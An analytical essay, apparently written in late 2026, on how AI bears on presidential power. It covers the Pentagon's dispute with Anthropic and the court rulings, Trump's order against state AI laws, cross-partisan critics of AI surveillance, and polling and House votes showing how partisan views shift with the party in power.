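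The two courts disagree about free speech. In the opinion quoted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas relied on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, and the Pentagon had responded by giving it a large contract. Officials acted against the company only when it turned down their terms. Lin noted that the Pentagon had worked under the two limits for two years and mentioned a supply-chain risk only after the dispute became public.

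The dates alone cannot establish the motive, because Amodei's statement of February 26 both rejected the terms and publicly criticized them. Lin had better evidence in the memo's complaint that Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". But Katsas was judging a narrower measure. Anthropic's refusal of the contract terms is enough to explain why the Pentagon would remove Claude from its systems, while Trump's and Hegseth's wider bans are much harder to explain without a wish to punish.

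The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could also affect other AI companies, because every developer shapes its models through training and so could "manipulate" them in the sense Katsas accepted. A developer that trained its models to refuse some orders would be especially vulnerable to this reasoning. The Pentagon asked only for lawful uses, so a model could in theory still refuse an order to shoot peaceful protesters. But the government's own lawyers would usually decide first whether an order was lawful, and the Pentagon could treat a model as a risk if it refused an order they had approved.

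A Democratic president could use this power too. Suppose that president's defense secretary demanded that Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, drop a condition on military use of its models. If SpaceX refused, the secretary could cite Katsas's opinion, and many of the people who cheered the Pentagon in 2026 would probably object.

### What has happened since

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to hear it, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive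 in three major cases since 2018. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when the debates in Congress suggest that lawmakers had other threats in mind.

Predictions about this case deserve some caution. In March, *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) called the designation a show of force that would not hold up legally. So far that prediction has been right about one statute and wrong about the other. Rozenshtein is not a neutral observer, since he also filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

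Many other outsiders took Anthropic's side. The court's docket lists briefs from the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, retired military officers, Catholic theologians, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google. It lists one supporting the Pentagon, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank. The range of Anthropic's supporters suggests that the objection is not just partisan. The difference in the number of briefs is less meaningful, because people who agreed with the Pentagon could leave the argument to government lawyers.

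Other companies have also felt the effects. In July, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) was advising military contractors to read line by line any request to certify whether they used Anthropic's products. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. A company that sees what happened to Anthropic may decide not to criticize the government, and no court will review that decision.

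The dispute is strong evidence that a democratic norm has weakened. Governments often drop suppliers, but no American president had previously tried to cut a domestic company off from the whole government and much of its private business after a public disagreement over contract terms. The dispute does not show that AI has made the presidency more powerful, because Trump and Hegseth used social media posts and two procurement laws, which they could also have tried to use against a radio manufacturer. AI mattered mainly because it made the outcome more important, and because a product that needs constant retraining gives its supplier lasting influence.

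### The order against state AI laws

Trump's order of December 11, 2025, was meant to replace differing state AI laws with a single, light set of national rules. Congress had declined to do this five months earlier, when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so this one relied on lawsuits and money. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, has to rest on the Constitution, an act of Congress or a rule that Congress has authorized.

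The order directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws. The Commerce Department was to publish a list of state laws it considered too burdensome, and states with such laws would lose access to part of a $42 billion program for expanding broadband. Other agencies were to consider giving grants only to states that agreed not to enforce such laws while receiving the money. The order also directed the president's advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would leave some state laws alone, including those on child safety and on state governments' own use of AI.

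The administration had serious reasons for wanting national rules. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, pointed out that a company may develop a model in one state, train it in another and sell it in all fifty, which makes AI a clear example of interstate commerce. Different rules in each state are also hardest on small companies. If every state required its own annual report and each report cost $20,000 to prepare, the total of $1 million a year would be trivial for Google but could ruin a company with ten employees. In the order, Trump added that the United States is racing its adversaries for supremacy in AI, so its companies must be free to innovate without "cumbersome regulation".

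This argument is stronger against some laws than others. In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law to prevent discrimination by AI systems used for decisions such as hiring and lending, and it covered many businesses that used AI but didn't develop it. The order singled out this law, claiming that it might force models to give false answers to avoid treating groups differently. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models is much narrower. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which can easily afford the legal costs.

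Republicans as well as Democrats objected. Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, said a few days before Trump signed the order that an executive order could not preempt state legislation, although Congress could. He had already called a ban on state AI regulation "a subsidy to Big Tech" that would keep states from protecting children or preventing online censorship. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri had opposed the ban in Congress, partly because he thought a federal system should let states try different rules. Among Democrats, Governor Gavin Newsom of California accused Trump and Sacks of running a con, and Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts called the order a gift to the president's billionaire friends.

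DeSantis and Newsom agree that the president should not override their legislatures, but they disagree about much of what those legislatures should do. Governors also have an interest in defending their own power. But DeSantis and Hawley opposed a president of their own party on a policy he cared about, which is better evidence of principle than criticism from an opponent.

### Can a president do this?

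Presidents of both parties have sued states. Obama's administration challenged an Arizona immigration law and won most of its case in the Supreme Court in 2012, and Biden's challenged a Texas law against abortion. But the Arizona case relied on detailed federal immigration statutes. Congress has passed no comparable law on AI, so the task force has to rely mainly on the Constitution or on statutes written for other purposes.

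One of the order's arguments is that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate business in other states. The Supreme Court made this harder to prove in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), which upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though most of the affected farmers were outside California. A state AI law that deliberately favored local companies would be easier to attack, but most of these laws treat all developers alike.

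The funding threat has a different weakness, because Congress controls spending. In 2017 Trump tried to withhold federal grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officers. The Ninth Circuit ruled against him the next year, because Congress had not authorized him to add that condition. The broadband program raises a similar problem, because Congress created it to bring internet access to places without it and said nothing about state AI laws. The government could reply that the program gives officials some discretion over the remaining money, and that the order tells agencies to act only as the law allows.

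In an early test of the strategy, the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI law in April 2026. The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's promise of equal protection because it exempted some uses of AI meant to increase diversity. Colorado's legislature replaced the law with a weaker one the next month, before the courts had ruled on the original. Federal pressure may have helped, but it was not the only cause. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, had expressed doubts when he signed the original law, and the state had already delayed it once.

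The episode suggests that a president can change state policy without winning a judgment. A state that faces an expensive lawsuit and the loss of broadband money may give way even if it would probably have won in court. Presidents have long used grants to influence schools, roads and policing, but such pressure is more troubling when it seeks a result that Congress has just rejected. After the 99–1 vote, Trump was acting without the support of the branch that is supposed to make such choices. The vote did not make his order illegal, because declining to pass a ban is different from forbidding the president to seek one in court.

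Like the Anthropic dispute, the order does not show that AI has enlarged the president's power, because lawyers and grant officers carried it out with methods that predate computers. It could, however, affect who can monitor the executive's use of AI later. California's law requires large developers to report serious safety incidents to a state agency and protects employees who raise safety concerns. If federal lawsuits ended those duties and Congress did not replace them, nearly all the officials who knew most about the strongest models would work for the president.

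## Who says the danger is not partisan, and do they mean the same thing?

Whoever becomes president in 2029 will inherit the powers Trump leaves behind. Unless the full D.C. Circuit reverses the ruling that allowed it, these will include the Pentagon's power to treat an AI company's limits on military use as a supply-chain risk. Fukuyama makes the broader point that any successor, Republican or Democratic, will inherit a larger presidency and have to decide where its limits lie. Many critics of AI in government similarly argue that each party should want limits now because nobody knows who the next president will be.

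Recent history supports the premises. The White House changed parties in six of the nine presidential elections from 1992 to 2024. On election day in 2024, The Intercept's *Trump Might Get Unfettered Surveillance Powers. How Did We Get Here?* pointed out that Congress had failed for a decade to limit the government's surveillance powers, which Trump would regain if he won. Forever Wars' *Biden's AI Spying Rules Are A Last Gift of Power To Trump* criticized Biden for bringing AI into surveillance just before a president focused on retribution took office.

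Safeguards are less likely than powers to survive a change of president. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI on his first day back in office. In *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis*, MacCleery (2026) called Biden's policy a decent start but "written in sand", and thought it had used up time that Congress could have spent on a law. A limit probably has to be in a statute to bind the next president.

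### Would both parties gain from a limit?

Suppose Congress is considering a law to stop every president from using AI to search purchased data about Americans. The law would deprive a party of a useful tool when it holds the White House and protect it from harm when the other party does. A party that expects to hold the White House with probability p gains from the law if (1 − p) × the harm prevented is greater than p × the value of the tool.

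| Party's chance of holding office | Harm must be more than | For the other party, harm must be more than |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 × the cost | 1 × the cost |
| 60% | 1.5 × the cost | 0.67 × the cost |
| 80% | 4 × the cost | 0.25 × the cost |
| 90% | 9 × the cost | 0.11 × the cost |

A party confident of winning is hard to persuade to limit presidential power, while its rival would accept almost any limit. When elections are close, both parties gain from a limit as long as the harm it prevents is slightly greater than what they give up by accepting it.

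AI makes a tool more useful to the party that has it and more dangerous to the party that doesn't. If usefulness and danger grow in proportion, agreeing to limit the tool is no easier than before. Agreement gets easier only if the danger grows faster, which seems likely for surveillance. A government that loses AI surveillance can still get warrants, but an opposition party may not recover if officials know all its plans and contacts.

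Timing is a bigger obstacle, because a law would restrict the party in office immediately. Trump has about two years left. If each party has an even chance in 2028, Republicans can expect to hold the White House for four of the next six years, and Democrats for two. A law that took effect now would benefit Republicans only if the harm it prevented in each year under a Democratic president were more than twice what they lost in each year under their own. If Congress delayed the law until January 2029, the harm prevented would only have to exceed the loss. *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Democrats won sweeping victories in the November midterms, so Republicans may also be less confident than they were.

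The president could also veto the law, and Rozenshtein finds it very hard to imagine Congress overriding the veto. A second-term president cannot run again, and so may care less than the party does about who holds the powers next. Law professor Aziz Huq treats such "political time horizons" as one cause of democratic backsliding, according to the European Center for Populism Studies' *The US Supreme Court Has Created the Conditions for Democratic Backsliding*.

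### What if AI helps the president's party stay in office?

The calculation so far assumes the tool doesn't affect who wins elections. Suppose holding the White House under the law is worth 10 points to a party, and the forbidden tool would add one more. If the party has an even chance of winning either way, it should support the law as long as the tool would do it more than one point of harm when it is in opposition.

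Suppose the tool also raises the ruling party's chance of staying in office from 50 to 80 percent. With the law, the party can expect 5 points (0.5 × 10). Without it, the party can expect 8.8 points (0.8 × 11) minus 20 percent of the harm it would suffer in opposition. The harm would have to exceed 19 points before the party preferred the law. If the tool guaranteed victory, no amount of harm would make the party prefer the law, because it would never be in opposition. The other party would badly want the law but have little chance of passing it.

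The bargain therefore works only if the parties strike it before either has such a tool. Forethought counts backsliding among the concrete paths to an AI-enabled coup, but there is little evidence so far that AI could move an American presidential election by anything like this much. In the persuasion experiments described earlier, the effects were modest and partly faded within a month. States also run the elections, although Fukuyama lists an attempt to assert federal authority over elections among Trump's expansions of power.

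### The fear of being watched

Most people who call the danger non-partisan are talking about surveillance. Brendan Steinhauser, a conservative activist, runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that educates policymakers and the public about advanced AI. In RealClearWire's *AI Surveillance Should Scare Both Democrats and Republicans* (2026), he concludes that "this is not political" and describes a growing consensus between progressives who want to hold ICE accountable and conservatives who fear big government. He reports that Massachusetts has spent millions of dollars tracking drivers and shares their locations with a network of more than 7,000 agencies and organizations.

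Some of Steinhauser's evidence is weak. He treats AI monitoring of staff at the Environmental Protection Agency as fact, though Reuters could not confirm it, and he presents the government's 1,700 reported uses of AI as a warning, though most were for science, medicine and office work. His subject is much wider than the presidency. He never mentions Trump and blames an alliance of federal, state and local governments with Silicon Valley. A governor or a police chief could do much of what he describes without help from the White House.

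Libertarians and free-market conservatives share this fear. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Bondank argues in *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance* (2026) that the camera company Flock promised to read license plates but built a system that can track dissenters. In a 2026 column for The Washington Times, Donald Kendal of the free-market Heartland Institute draws a similar lesson from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Government Surveillance Reform Act* (2026) addresses people who want AI to advance quickly. It argues that Congress can restrain the government without slowing the technology down, by closing legal loopholes that are older than AI.

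Civil-liberties groups on the left have made this argument for years. Before the 2024 election, Kia Hamadanchy of the ACLU said in Time's *Fears of a Trump Win Add Urgency* that the issue was "not just what you think of this president" but how the powers might be abused in the wrong hands. Another advocate told the magazine that the same principles should protect visitors to gun shops and abortion clinics. In March 2026, Demand Progress' *Artificial Intelligence, Mass Surveillance, and Reform of Section 702 of FISA* presented a broad coalition's case to the leaders of both parties in Congress.

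Brown (2026), in *Civil rights era surveillance threatened dissent. AI is a bigger threat*, draws on the history of the civil rights movement. That history supports the claim that party matters little. The FBI ran its secret program against domestic political groups from 1956 to 1971, under two Republican and two Democratic presidents. Robert Kennedy, a Democratic attorney general, approved the FBI's wiretaps on Martin Luther King Jr.

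Democratic officials are more likely to name Trump. In April 2026 Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon told colleagues that anyone who renewed Section 702 without real reform would be responsible when "the Trump team" abused it (Wyden, 2026, *Wyden Warns of AI-Powered Surveillance and Calls for Reforms to FISA*). This sounds partisan, but Wyden has also challenged his own party's officials. In 2013 he asked Obama's intelligence director, James Clapper, whether the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, and Edward Snowden's leaks soon showed this was false. The Congressional Hispanic Caucus, whose members are all Democrats, complained more generally that agencies were exploiting gaps in outdated privacy laws.

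### The fear of a government that cannot refuse

A smaller group of critics worries less about government surveillance than about who will carry out the government's orders. John and Nisha Whitehead, who run the Rutherford Institute, a civil-liberties organization, point out in *AI Authoritarianism* (2026) that Trump is cutting the federal workforce while automating its work. They think the result may be a stronger government rather than a smaller one, with "fewer human beings to question its orders". In September the administration launched America.gov, an AI-powered site through which people will eventually deal with federal agencies.

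The Whiteheads grant that AI can shorten backlogs and simplify forms, but they argue that the Constitution makes the government slow on purpose. Warrants, trials and appeals are all inefficient, they write, and "they are supposed to be". In an earlier essay, *The Rise of the Immortal Dictator*, John Whitehead argued that the danger does not depend only on the ruler's character, because AI surveillance would serve "tyrants and benevolent dictators alike".

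The Whiteheads overstate two points. They write that machines do not object, but many AI models refuse flagrant requests, as the tests described earlier found. They also suggest that AI is taking over the work of the employees who left, but the evidence for that is still thin. They link to a report that the General Services Administration, which lost nearly 40 percent of its staff, wants to automate a million hours of work. About 500 people could do that much work in a year, while the Whiteheads count more than 270,000 people who have left the government.

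Their work appeals to readers with very different politics. The New American, a right-wing magazine, reprinted their October essay nine days after it appeared. The left-wing magazine CounterPunch had earlier carried Whitehead and Whitehead's *The Algocracy Agenda* (2025). Some of those readers probably think of federal bureaucrats when they read about tyranny, and others think of Trump.

Legal scholars have developed the same idea in more detail. Rozenshtein ended his lecture by telling supporters of the unitary executive theory that their theory, combined with AI, would have consequences they had not anticipated and probably would not want, because the friction they dislike may be what prevents tyranny. Another article in Lawfare argues that AI naturally favors the executive branch because it is the most unified. This is the most non-partisan version of the argument, since it depends on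 how the branches work and not on who runs them. But the article also observes that partisanship drives Congress more than any wish to defend its own powers, which is a reason to doubt that legislators would accept the bargain even when it would help them.

### Does it matter who the president is?

Nelson and Fields-Meyer (2024), in *The AI Dangers of a Second Trump Presidency*, tied the danger to one candidate. Both had advised Biden and Kamala Harris on technology. Trump had promised to repeal Biden's order on AI, which they called the country's best hedge against AI's risks. They warned that Americans would be on their own if an employer used AI to spy on them, a seller used it to cheat them, or an algorithm wrongly cut a veteran's benefits. Most of their examples involve unregulated companies, and they do not discuss a president who uses AI against opponents.

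Nelson and Fields-Meyer were right that Trump would repeal the executive order they were defending. But the order was a poor safeguard because any new president could cancel it, so it would last only while one party kept winning.

The president's character still makes some difference. If AI increases the power of whoever uses it, as Schneier and Sanders argue, the result depends partly on who that is. A president who has threatened to punish opponents is more likely to misuse surveillance than one who hasn't. Voters should take this into account when choosing between candidates, but legislators writing a statute that may last 30 years also have to plan for future presidents they can't predict.

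Some critics make it hard for the other side to join them. An essay in Common Dreams, a progressive outlet, blamed the push to deregulate AI on an alliance of Silicon Valley billionaires, Trump's ideologues and Christian nationalists. Many conservative Christians also distrust AI companies but are unlikely to accept that description. Objections to individual officials have a different weakness. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Bad Few Weeks for Mass Surveillance* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Democrats refused to renew surveillance powers until Trump replaced Bill Pulte, the acting director of national intelligence. Replacing Pulte would have met their demand without changing the powers.

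### The letter from Trump's allies

In May 2026 more than 60 of Trump's supporters signed a letter asking him to take more control of AI. The letter, organized by the conservative group Humans First, called for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous models before release, according to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release*. The signers included Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist; Amy Kremer, a Tea Party activist; Steinhauser; and dozens of pastors and regional activists, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*.

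The signers feared AI that could help someone design a bioweapon, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. They noted that the government already controls nuclear materials and certifies aircraft. The Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026) quotes their view that "we cannot trust these companies to police themselves". This is a strong argument for testing, because a company racing its competitors has a reason to cut corners.

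But the power to approve models would also give the government power over the companies that make them. If the White House had held this power in February 2026, it could have threatened to withhold approval from Anthropic's next model without having to rely on two procurement statutes. A president could also hold back a model that refused improper orders and approve a more obedient one.

Steinhauser had warned against big government three months earlier. His two positions are compatible if an agency tests models under published rules and Congress supervises it. In another article, he urged Trump to work openly with Congress on a federal framework that would not give the technology companies unlimited power. But the letter asked for an executive order, which a president can write, change and cancel alone.

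Another conservative made this objection within days. Robert Maginnis, a retired Army officer at the evangelical Family Research Council, wrote in The Washington Stand's *The MAGA Revolt Against AI Reveals a Deeper Battle Over Authority* (2026) that power to approve AI "outlasts any single administration". He cited the IRS's extra scrutiny of 292 conservative groups under Obama, and at least seventeen significant errors in the FBI's applications to monitor a Trump campaign associate. Maginnis also fears AI companies, and thinks Christians should reject the choice between Silicon Valley and Washington. His alternatives include transparency, constitutional restraint and local influence. These would make government abuse less likely, but he does not explain who would stop a company from releasing a model that could help build a bioweapon.

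Trump did not give the signers what they wanted. He postponed a draft order in late May, a decision Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) credited to the industry's leaders. On June 2 he signed a nearly identical one (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The order set up a voluntary review and disclaimed any authority to require licenses, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. Yet two weeks later Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported that the administration had forced Anthropic to cut off access to one of its most advanced models. A president may be able to control the release of AI without formal power to approve it, in which case a court may have no published standard to apply.

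The administration also kept the details of its review confidential. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organizations asked Trump to publish them, because a government that sees the strongest models first may be able to deny them to everyone else. The signers disagree about how much to regulate AI. They included Americans for Prosperity, a free-market group; the Center for American Progress, which is close to the Democratic Party; and Steinhauser's Alliance.

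### Government or companies?

The critics disagree most sharply about whether to fear the government or the companies more. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute saw the Pentagon's threats against Anthropic as executive overreach, and worried that other companies would learn what the government is willing to do to get its way. MacCleery, who works for the Latino civil rights organization UnidosUS, thinks the companies are becoming strong enough to displace the government. She calls the problem bipartisan in a different sense, because both parties depend on the same rich donors. She cites an analysis that found 300 billionaires and their families gave 19 percent of all contributions in the 2024 federal elections. She wants stronger regulation, which would give federal agencies more to do.

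They also disagree about speed. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, complains that the Trump administration is letting companies do as they like while AI slips out of human control. The Whiteheads see slowness as a protection. Both can be right if the government moves quickly to regulate companies and slowly to punish citizens, but the same president would direct both, and might use the faster powers against citizens.

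Shared language can hide these differences. The America First Policy Institute's *America First AI Agenda* warns that the United States must not "become China" by using AI for mass surveillance and "authoritarian power consolidation". Almost every critic in this debate could have written that. But Joel Thayer, who works for the same institute, filed the brief supporting the Pentagon against Anthropic. He may have thought that Congress, rather than companies, should set limits on surveillance.

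These are several different concerns described in similar terms, but they overlap on one important point. Critics from Cato to the ACLU object to officials searching the records of people they have no reason to suspect, and their reasons would apply to any president. Critics agree much less about AI companies. The Whiteheads and the legal scholars are nearly alone in worrying mainly about a president who controls the government through obedient software.

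People best show that their concern is non-partisan when they are willing to deny a power to a president they support. The signers of the May letter instead asked Trump to take a new power and praised his leadership. Trump himself urged Republicans to "KILL" the surveillance law in 2024, then asked Congress to renew it without reforms once he was back in office. Foundation for American Innovation's *Time to Make a Deal* (2026) notes that presidents of both parties have opposed a warrant requirement once it would restrict their own FBI. Similarly, Democrats in Congress largely supported renewing the law in 2024, when Biden was president, according to Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026).

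## Do voters and Congress treat it as a shared concern?

Voters and legislators who fear a power itself, and not just the president who holds it, should hold the same view when the other party takes over. Most polls cannot test this because each was taken under a single president. But pollsters have repeated a few questions since Biden left office, and the House has voted on the same surveillance law under Biden and under Trump. Political scientists have also run experiments on whether voters hold their own party to the rules they want the other party to follow.

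### Worry about AI in general

Both parties are uneasy about AI. In a poll taken from May 29 to June 1, 2026, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought it was advancing too quickly, according to YouGov's *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more*. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults from March 19 to 23, 88 percent of Democrats and 59 percent of Republicans said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* also found that majorities in both parties thought the government had done too little.

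These answers are not evidence that people fear a president with AI, because someone who wants more regulation may want the president to have more power over AI companies, as the signers of the May letter did. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) reports that 52 percent of voters consider Big Tech a greater threat to the country than big government, while 47 percent fear the government more. In 2019, 58 percent feared the government more and 35 percent feared the companies more. Republicans are now split, although very conservative voters still fear the government more, by 11 points.

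### Agreement on principles, division over people

Democrats and Republicans agree on general principles for the government's own use of AI, but they divide when a poll question involves the Trump administration. The clearest examples come from the weeks of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. On February 25, 2026, the day before Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms, Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults for ITIF, a technology policy think tank. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 74 percent of Democrats and 71 percent of Republicans agreed that using AI to monitor Americans without a warrant violates the Fourth Amendment. But 54 percent of Republicans supported using emergency laws to force AI companies to comply with the government, compared with 28 percent of Democrats. At least a quarter of Republicans must have held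 both views, since 71 and 54 percent add up to 125 percent.

About two weeks later, Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) described the dispute to 1,541 registered voters and asked whether they sided with Anthropic or with Hegseth. The table shows this result alongside three from the earlier poll.

| Statement | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology companies have a responsibility to limit how their products are used, even if the government disagrees (ITIF) | 73% | 65% | 8 |
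| AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance (ITIF) | 58% | 43% | 15 |
| Penalizing Anthropic is government overreach, among people aware of the dispute (ITIF) | 57% | 39% | 18 |
| Sides with Anthropic over Hegseth (Change Research) | 78% | 14% | 64 |

Change Research wrote that support for Anthropic "holds across party lines", but 62 percent of Republicans in its own poll sided with Hegseth. Naming Hegseth in the poll probably widened the gap between the parties, though it may not be the only reason. Trump publicly attacked Anthropic between the two polls, so Republicans had also learned which side their president was on.

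Republicans are more cautious about government use of AI when the target is Americans. Data for Progress (2026), a progressive polling firm, asked 1,251 likely voters from March 6 to 8 whether the government should be able to compel AI companies to provide unrestricted access to their technology. Republicans agreed by 55 to 36 percent when the purpose was military operations, while Democrats disagreed by 67 to 27. When the purpose was analyzing citizens' personal data, both parties disagreed, Republicans by 52 to 40 percent and Democrats by 74 to 23. The military question mentioned competition with China and Russia, which may have raised support. Quinnipiac University asked about military use of AI in "surveillance for security purposes", without specifying whom the military would watch. Republicans, many of whom may have pictured foreign enemies, supported this by 61 to 23 percent, and Democrats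 opposed it by 60 to 30.

### Trust changes with the president

YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026), a survey of 1,003 citizens from June 15 to 18, asked how concerned people were that the government could use surveillance "to target political opponents or suppress dissent". Fifty-six percent of Democrats and 23 percent of Republicans were very concerned. YouGov (2025) found almost the same figures a year earlier. Including people who were somewhat concerned raises the 2026 totals to 84 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans. This is some of the best polling evidence for a shared concern, because most Republicans were concerned even while their own party held the White House. However, 69 percent of Republicans approved of how Trump was handling surveillance, compared with 4 percent of Democrats. Many Republicans seem to believe that a president could misuse these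 powers, but not that Trump is doing so.

Part of the gap may reflect lasting differences between the parties rather than opinions of Trump. In the same survey, 45 percent of Republicans and 41 percent of Democrats found it acceptable for the government to monitor gun owners' online activity. If Republicans only wanted the government to watch their opponents, they should have objected to this more than Democrats did. Republicans may be more willing than Democrats to accept surveillance in general, or they may trust the people now in charge of it. A poll taken under one president cannot separate these explanations.

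Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) provides better evidence because it compares answers from 2024, when Biden was president, with answers from February 2026.

| Little or no confidence in... | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
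| companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

Republicans went from being 16 points more doubtful of the government than Democrats to 13 points less doubtful, a swing of 29 points. The swing on companies was 13 points, perhaps because people associated the companies with Trump. Among all adults, doubt about the government rose only from 62 to 67 percent, so the total doesn't show most of the change. This is a reason for caution about other totals. Rocco (2026) reports in *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* that 76 percent of adults were concerned about AI enabling unprecedented government surveillance, but such a figure could stay the same for years while the parties switched positions.

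Republicans and Democrats have switched positions on a related question, whether they feel free to speak their minds. In 2022, under Biden, 52 percent of Republicans and 32 percent of Democrats said they did not. When YouGov asked a similar question in 2025, under Trump, the figures were 25 percent of Republicans and 43 percent of Democrats.

### The Senate's 99–1 vote

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from Trump's budget bill. Two White House advisers, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, had supported the ban, and it was the top priority of major companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Republican senators voted down a measure that their president's advisers wanted.

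Senators' stated reasons for removing the ban on state AI laws had little to do with presidential power. Axios (2025) reported that some valued their own states' AI laws and some worried that states would lose popular internet grants. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who proposed removing the ban, told MeriTalk that the ban could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". Her Democratic partner, Maria Cantwell, defended state consumer protection laws and mentioned robocalls and deepfakes in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

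The senators also agreed less than the margin suggests. Blackburn had reached a deal with Ted Cruz, the ban's champion, to shorten it to five years and exempt some state laws, according to Inside Privacy. The deal collapsed during the night of voting, and Cruz then voted to remove the ban, leaving Thom Tillis of North Carolina as the only senator to oppose its removal. A vote on the compromise might have been much closer.

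Voters in both parties seem to share the senators' view of state AI laws. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative research group, surveyed voters three times in 2025 and found "overwhelming bipartisan opposition" to overriding those laws. So the 99–1 vote is good evidence that both parties distrust AI companies and want states to be able to regulate them, but it reveals little about whether either party would restrict a president's own use of AI.

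### Surveillance votes under two presidents

Section 702, the law on collecting foreigners' messages, is a better test because agencies can also search the collection for messages from Americans. The House voted to renew the law in April 2024, under Biden, and in April 2026, under Trump. Neither bill required a warrant to search for Americans' messages. The 2024 figures come from the House's roll call, and the 2026 figures are calculated from totals that New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported.

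| | April 2024 (Biden) | April 2026 (Trump) |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats for renewal | 147 of 206 (71%) | 42 of 211 (20%) |
| Republicans for renewal | 126 of 214 (59%) | about 193 of 215 (90%) |
| Result | 273–147 | 235–191 |

Each party gave the law much more support when its own president would use it. The House had some new members by 2026, and the bills differed, but these changes don't come close to explaining a 51-point fall in support among Democrats. The 2026 bill was somewhat stricter as written. According to Michigan Public's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026), it required federal law enforcement to get a lawyer's approval before targeted searches for Americans' information and made misuse punishable by up to five years in prison.

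The House also voted in 2024 on an amendment to require a warrant, which failed in a 212–212 tie. Republicans supported it 128 to 86, while Democrats, whose president opposed it, voted against it 126 to 84. By June 2026 the progressive Democrat Pramila Jayapal was refusing to support renewing the law without a warrant requirement, and she predicted that one would pass if Republican leaders allowed a vote, according to Townhall (2026). The House has not yet held that vote.

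Trump's reversal on the law since 2024 probably had some influence on Republicans. In 2026 he summoned Republican holdouts to the White House to press them to renew it without changes. Legis1 (2026), citing other outlets, reported that the lobbying won over Jim Jordan, chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, who had been skeptical.

Some members did vote against their own president. Fifty-nine House Democrats opposed renewal under Biden, and 22 Republicans opposed it under Trump. Jim Himes of Connecticut, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, supported renewal under both presidents. The Washington Examiner's *42 House Democrats bail Johnson out on three-year extension* notes that some Republican holdouts demanded an unrelated ban on a government digital currency, so votes against party leaders were not always about privacy.

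### Why the law lapsed

The three-year bill stalled in the Senate. Republicans and Democrats had already blocked a longer renewal in mid-April, leaving only a ten-day extension (Caldwell, 2026, *FISA Spy Powers Vote a Late-Night Trainwreck on House Floor*). On April 30 the House voted 261–111 for another 45 days (Michigan Public, 2026). Legis1 counted 85 Democrats and 26 Republicans against. Many Democrats, then, had rejected three more years of the program but were willing to accept six more weeks.

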